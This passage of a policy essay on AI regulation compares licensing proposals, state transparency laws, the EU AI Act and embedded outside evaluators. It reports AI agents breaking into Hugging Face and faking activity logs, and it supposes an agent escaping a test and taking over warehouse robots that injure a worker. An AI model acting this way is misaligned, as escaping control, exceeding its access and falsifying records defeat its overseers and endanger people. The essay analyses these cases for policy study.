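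After approval, the agency would keep monitoring the model. The company would report incidents and apply again after a major change, which could be hard to define because developers alter their models constantly. The agency could revoke the licence if the model proved more dangerous than it had appeared in testing. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would work roughly this way. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power.

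### The FRONTIER Act and the plans in the House

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more detailed bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). The Act would not require approval before release. Developers would publish safety information, the largest would also hire licensed outside verifiers, and the government could stop a model only in an emergency.

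The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping human control.

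The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings. Anyone who broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

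These limits address several fears that the Sanders–Casar bill raises. The secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, notify Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger had passed. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds that catastrophe was imminent. That would stop an administration from claiming a harsher power under an older law.

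Under the Act, no court could review a provisional order before the secretary had issued a final one, except on a constitutional claim, so a company could be shut down for 45 days without ordinary judicial review. A judge could then consider only whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful, and would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. The Act also defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this includes a present risk of harm that is far off, so a model that could help someone build a cyberweapon might count as an imminent risk for as long as it existed.

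The Act's administrative provisions seem inadequate for the powers it grants. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the Act for using only one line in the definitions to create the under secretary who would write the rules and license the verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. The lack of a channel also weakens the emergency power, because the secretary can't act on a danger that only a company's employees know about. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but an engineer may notice a danger before there is an incident to report.

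The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same week, would give emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers would also have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The FRONTIER Act reserves the emergency power to the commerce secretary, so Congress could not sensibly pass both bills unchanged.

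In November 2026, House members were working on further plans, including one that would let officials order corrections to a model. A correction can be less severe than a block, since the model might stay in use while its developer repaired it. But an official who chooses the repair is helping to design the product, and Hayek's doubts about what officials can know apply more strongly to that choice than to a decision that a model is too dangerous to release. The FRONTIER Act would only require the secretary to describe any correction that would remove the danger, though a company facing suspension would probably treat the description as an instruction.

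### Doctors, plumbers and midwives

The libertarian case against licensing owes a great deal to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that even doctors should not need a licence. He thought the medical profession used its control over entry, which came partly from its influence over medical schools, to keep doctors scarce and well paid. As a result, he argued, some patients received worse care or none. He preferred certification, in which the state says who is qualified but patients may choose anyone. Under an equivalent system for AI, the government would rate a model's safety but could not block its release.

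A rating helps a customer who reads it but not a bystander. Friedman acknowledged this problem with the example of an incompetent physician who starts an epidemic. He accepted that harm to third parties was a serious argument for licensing, but thought it explained little of what licensing boards did. Harm to third parties is the main argument for licensing the most dangerous AI models.

Later research supports much of what Friedman said about incomes. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) reports a survey of about 2,500 Americans, which found that 29 percent of workers needed a government licence. Licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one, though some of the gap may reflect skills the survey did not measure. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and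 Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others do not. It estimates that licensing reduces the value workers and customers get from an occupation by 12 percent, even after allowing for better service.

Evidence that licensing improves service is often hard to find. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied an online market for home services such as plumbing. They found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with higher customer satisfaction.

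Midwives are a better comparison, because their mistakes can kill. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Licensing seems most likely to help when errors are grave and customers cannot judge quality, and both conditions apply to frontier AI. But health officials in 1920 knew a good deal about safe births, including the value of clean hands. Nobody knows as much about how to make a powerful AI system safe, so an AI agency could test for known dangers but could not certify good practice with the same confidence.

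### Drug approval

Drug approval is the closest parallel to approving AI models, because an agency evaluates each product, and wrongly approving or rejecting one can kill people. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the number of drugs introduced before and after the law with the number that earlier trends predicted. The number of new drugs fell by more than half, and Peltzman estimated that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it.

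A 1992 reform provides stronger evidence on the effects of delay. Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency began working to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They attributed at most 56,000 lost years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. An AI agency could copy the reform, though relying on industry fees might encourage the regulatory capture that Stigler described.

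Review deadlines can also create risks. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had several times the usual odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, OpenAI's framework may carry a similar risk, because it would allow a model to be released if the review deadline were missed.

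Thalidomide is the best-known case of approval preventing harm. The sedative damaged about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it. Under the law at the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, which gave the agency a veto much like the one in the Senate draft. Kelsey kept objecting that the safety evidence was incomplete. She was worried mostly about nerve damage and did not know about the birth defects. Her demand for evidence delayed the drug long enough for a different danger to become visible, which could easily happen with AI. But she did this under the older, lighter law, so the case supports a safety veto better than it supports everything Congress added in 1962.

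### Nuclear power

Opponents of AI licensing often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulators stifled. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of a new reactor for the first time since 1978. The loss may have been large, because air pollution from coal kills many people. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear electricity had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by 2009. More reactors would presumably have prevented more deaths.

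Regulation was only one cause of the decline. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down five decades of American costs. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from items other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Some of that work was done to satisfy regulators, but falling productivity also raised costs. South Korea licenses reactors too, yet its building costs fell over time, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016).

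Safety requirements also did some visible good. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, its containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable structure. Two accidents are limited evidence, but engineers understand why the building worked. Developers have no equivalent for a superhuman AI system, so regulators could require containment without being able to specify what would provide it. A long review would also do proportionately more damage to an AI company than to a reactor company, because AI models improve in months while a reactor design can remain useful for decades.

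### The cost of each mistake

Licensing errors are easy to misjudge when dangerous models are rare. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, to a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. In an average year, the test would block 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe.

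Ignoring the cost of running it, the test is still worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than 2.1 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (1.9 divided by 0.9). The table shows how the break-even point moves when one part of the example changes.

| Version of the example | Dangerous models blocked a year | Safe models blocked a year | Harm ratio needed to justify the test |
|---|---|---|---|
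| Original | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Test catches only half of dangerous models | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| One dangerous model every ten years | 0.09 | 1.99 | 22 |
| Test catches 99% but fails 40% of safe models | 0.99 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

If a wrongful block costs society $1 billion and a dangerous release costs $10 billion, the original test saves $7.1 billion a year. If each wrongful block costs $6 billion, because the models would have sped up medical research, the same test loses $2.4 billion a year. A wrongful block would cost less if the company could repair its model and pass a month later. Blocking a dangerous model saves less if a competitor outside the agency's reach soon releases an equally dangerous one.

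The stricter test in the last row shows how officials can go too far. It blocks 0.09 more dangerous models a year than the original test, but also 5.7 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least about 63 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Milton and Rose Friedman explained in *Free to Choose* (1980) why an agency might tighten the test anyway. An official who approves a deadly drug becomes notorious, but people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know it existed.

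Even among drugs, how strict approval should be depends on the stakes. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The usual standard accepts a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that the FDA should accept a chance of 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had few treatments, but less than 2 percent for prostate cancer.

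By the same logic, an agency should be lenient with a model whose worst likely effect is fraud and strict with one that could help start a pandemic. But the original test still lets through one dangerous model every ten years on average. If that model could kill everyone, approval would be an inadequate safeguard, and the example would support a pause or a ban instead of a licence.

### Small developers and open models

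A high threshold protects most small developers. The FRONTIER Act applies above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level in the Sanders–Casar bill. That much computation would cost roughly $110 million at a rental price of $2 an hour per H100 chip. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even as training became more efficient.

However, when someone modifies a model, the Act counts the computation used for the original. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a very large downloadable model might therefore count as a frontier developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the basic transparency duties would apply to frontier developers of any size. Most start-ups can afford a report, but they might not be able to afford a full licence application, and waiting for a licence could ruin a company with six months of cash. Congress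 could exempt modifications below a certain cost, though some cheap modifications remove a model's safeguards.

Openly released models are the hardest case because their developers publish the weights, the numbers produced in training that anyone needs to run the model. An agency can make a company switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall thousands of downloaded copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions and bind anyone who knowingly acted together with the developer, but it probably would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

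Approval makes more sense before an open release than before almost any other, because an open release cannot be undone. For the same reason, a cautious official would rarely grant it. Outside researchers would then have fewer powerful models to examine, and users would depend more on the handful of companies that Duncan fears. Foreign developers such as DeepSeek could still publish weights abroad, and the government would have to police downloads to keep those weights from Americans. A staged release would do less damage. The developer could offer the model on its own servers for some months and publish the weights if no serious danger appeared, though people would have to wait to run it themselves.

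### Whether a licence would restrict speech

The First Amendment may limit what Congress can license. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued so that he could publish a program he had written. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licence was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, and the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code, but added that the government may have good reason to regulate what the code does.

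Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers can read code to understand one another's ideas but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. A developer can reply that publishing weights shares knowledge with other researchers, and that the model's answers are expression. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. A court would probably be more willing to accept a narrow rule about biological weapons than a power to refuse any model that officials disliked, which they could use to block models for the political views in their answers.

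In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. The court also put the burden of proof on the censor. If model weights count as speech, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be legally vulnerable, even though the Act lets companies bring constitutional claims. Congress could remove much of that risk by letting companies challenge an order in court the day they receive it.

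## Transparency laws in California and New York

California and New York require frontier AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published and report the most serious incidents. Neither state requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, so nearly all the evidence comes from California. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

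### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

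Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This objection can't have been his only reason, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models.

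After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report stressed transparency and reporting. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to match, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The rewritten bill left out SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

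### What the two laws require

New York's law was also stricter at first. The version passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the March 2026 amendments copied most of California's wording.

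The comparison below uses the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended New York law in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Frontier model** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| **Large frontier developer** | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
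| **Deadline for most serious incidents** | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same |
| **Whistleblower protection** | For staff who handle the risk of serious incidents | None in the Act |
| **Registration** | None | A statement every two years and a share of the office's costs |
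| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The computation threshold and the definition of a catastrophic risk are the same as in the federal FRONTIER Act.

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if so, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The states do not prescribe these policies, so a company could set its danger thresholds very high and still obey the law. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can relax a rule before telling the public.

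Frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts such as its website, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

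The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties under both laws, but neither law sets a fine for failing to meet them.

SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

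SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover an engineer who notices a danger but has no safety role. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group of employees covered. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but that law is less useful for a danger that involves no violation, which is common in a field with so few rules. SB 53's reporting channels also do not include journalists.

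### One incident under both laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue is testing an unreleased frontier model at its offices in San Francisco and New York. On Monday 1 March 2027, an AI agent escapes from the test. The company notices but doesn't know where the agent has gone. Neither state's law requires a report yet, unless the agent deceived the company in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

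At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, an engineer finds records showing that the agent took control of robots in a Nevada warehouse and that one of them broke a worker's arm. Because the loss of control caused an injury, this is now a "critical safety incident" in both states. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the company having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so that report is due at 10 a.m. on Friday. California allows 15 days from discovery, until 17 March. The company might argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigators confirmed the cause on Thursday, which would move the California deadline to 19 March.

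If the agent still controls the robots and could seriously injure someone else, the company must alert an authority that can respond, probably the police in Nevada, within 24 hours. The reports to California and New York can be very short. They need the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and a note of whether it arose from internal use.

Neither law requires the company to tell the warehouse's owner, the injured worker or the public about the incident. Both exempt the reports from public-records requests, so the public might first learn of it in early 2028, from anonymized annual summaries. If the managers decide not to report the incident, a member of the safety team can report it to California's attorney general. Missing both deadlines could cost the company up to $2 million, or 0.1 percent of its yearly revenue.

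If the robots hurt nobody but destroyed $200 million worth of goods, the company would not have to report anything to either state unless the agent's deception qualified. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and property damage counts only above $1 billion.

### What the laws have produced in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically harming anyone. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

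The decision was less obvious than that sounds. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) goes through the four kinds of reportable incident. Three require kinds of harm that did not occur. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and that the episode demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. They thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR's investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The third condition is still debatable, though an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents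 seems like reasonable evidence of increased risk.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, because the bill's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if no one was injured. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of serious harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument.

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services has a portal for reports from developers and the public, but its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

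Many AI companies published safety frameworks before the law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by December 2025. CSIS finds a similar pattern across the American states, where modest bills that mirror industry practice have passed and more demanding ones have failed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading companies with publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

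Companies also change their frameworks without making the changes clear. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what was new. The accounts failed to identify 64 percent of material changes properly, and missed 30 percent altogether. Three-quarters of all the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the accounts were more likely to omit a weakening than a strengthening. An AI system did the first round of coding and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Some of the revisions also predate SB 53, but the law does not prevent the practice, because it requires developers to justify a revision but not to list what changed. Requiring a list would be a simple improvement, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for its main safety policy.

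No official finding of non-compliance with SB 53, or penalty under it, has become public. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first known accusation, alleging that OpenAI had breached its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, critics told Fortune that the models involved appeared to have reached the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. This could matter more than the missing incident report, because failing to follow the framework violates the law even if nobody is hurt.

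When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, it relied on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, voluntary disclosure left out most of the incidents, and SB 53 may not have required the company to reveal any of them.

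### The limited-government case for disclosure, and against it

People who distrust regulators can accept a disclosure law more easily than a licence, because the developer still decides whether to release a model. Disclosure lets customers, insurers, journalists and rival engineers judge the developer's safety plans. This fits Hayek's view that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, and the law resembles Mill's proposed register of poison sales.

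Dean Ball, a technology-policy writer, opposed SB 1047 while at the free-market Mercatus Center. In 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Time* for more transparency from AI companies. They disagreed about how dangerous AI would soon become, but both wanted the evidence that might settle the question. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

Other advocates of limited government object that transparency laws compel speech. NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, challenged a California law that required websites to report on how their services might harm children. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. A company could make the same argument against having to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. Courts are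 more tolerant when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about its products, such as the date of an accident. SB 53's incident reports fit that description better than its risk assessments do. But a court would probably treat SB 53 more leniently than the children's law, because it concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than the effects of lawful speech.

The complaint about paperwork is weak under the current thresholds, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue has very little to publish and the largest developers were writing frameworks anyway. It would be stronger if the duties grew. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to add compulsory monitoring of models during development and stricter cybersecurity. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez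 (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, who said that the expense could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he allowed that the new safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI had made the same argument about smaller firms a year earlier, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

Some opponents fear that disclosure is a first step towards control, and New York gives them some grounds. From January, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to build, release or operate a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because the Act gives the state no general power to refuse a completed statement. But the new office decides what the statement must contain and can write further reporting rules, the kind of discretion Hayek distrusted. In May, seven weeks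 after the amendments became law, the senator who had introduced them proposed another bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would require yearly checks by outside verifiers. Newsom has also moved towards the bill he rejected. In September he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

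The prediction that disclosure leads to demands for more rules has been right so far. But these demands came just after AI agents had attacked a company, and politicians would have made them even in a state with no rules. A disclosure law might even slow the growth of controls if its reports showed that a feared danger was small.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

People who want stricter regulation think these laws achieve too little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", without verified compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. Neither Act gives officials the power to stop a dangerous release, and California's maximum fine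 is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The laws have some force because they turn a company's voluntary promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked mostly embarrassment. But the legal duty also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

The main defence of transparency laws is that governments need evidence before they can regulate well. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while regulating late may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by getting companies to share what they know while the state builds the capacity to check their claims. They call the law a "critical first step" that needs better incident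 reporting and more outside assessment. Some of them have an interest in the outcome, as one has since joined the state office that receives the reports and another has joined Anthropic.

This defence makes sense only if the evidence arrives, and the Hugging Face attack was a poor start. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report dangerous or unexpected behaviour before anyone is hurt, and would let agencies investigate. They also note that requiring companies to share risk assessments can give them a reason not to make any, unless the law sets minimum standards for the assessments. Earlier reporting is easy to reconcile with limited government because it forbids nothing. Investigative powers are harder to accept, but without them a state has to rely on the account of the company whose model caused the problem.

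The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and sending their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code requires signatories to decide whether to proceed with a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). It also gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is injured, so it fits the Hugging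 Face attack better than SB 53 does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from the market, which brings the EU closer to licensing than either American state. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be up to $60 million for the company in the warehouse example.

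## Independent evaluators and private auditors

Under a transparency law, the public mostly has to trust what a developer writes about itself. Outside evaluators can check some of it, and in autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. A more ambitious idea is for governments to license private verifiers and legally protect companies that pass their checks. This attracts people who favour limited government because it could provide expert oversight without a powerful central agency. In both arrangements, though, the overseer usually depends on the company it oversees for access or money.

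### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that examines models' inner workings.

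The comparison below also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** (six people) | The company's level of risk, its incidents and how its safeguards work | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team sees | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact set categories of information |
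| **Apollo at OpenAI** (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence; what employees say needs its confirmation or independent proof |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Samples of the model, its tests and its monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
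| **Transluce at OpenAI** (six weeks from December) | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety cases | OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on models used only inside the company |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Training runs, to find and fix problems | The inner workings of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

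Anthropic's terms are broader. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, lists the main things that six people from METR cannot see: customer data, lawyers' confidential advice and, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the designs because METR also works with its competitors and might leak them by accident. It encourages employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

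Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access at OpenAI, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

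The restriction on conversations matters because documents usually record what a company decided, while an engineer can tell an evaluator which test everyone distrusts. An engineer who has to go through management first may prefer to say nothing.

### Who pays, and what happens when they disagree

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR also declined payment for its study of Anthropic's research. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic is discussing a trial in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for some of their embedded work themselves. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is far too big to depend on one client, but it has reason to be tactful about a business partner. Anthropic says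 it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source of funding exists. It aims to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December.

Goodfire's independence is also doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea.

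Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it may redact, but METR can state publicly what access it received and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November study of Anthropic's research speed, METR writes that the company could redact any non-public information, rather than only certain categories. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. OpenAI may not redact a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence for the finding, so readers have to trust Apollo's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

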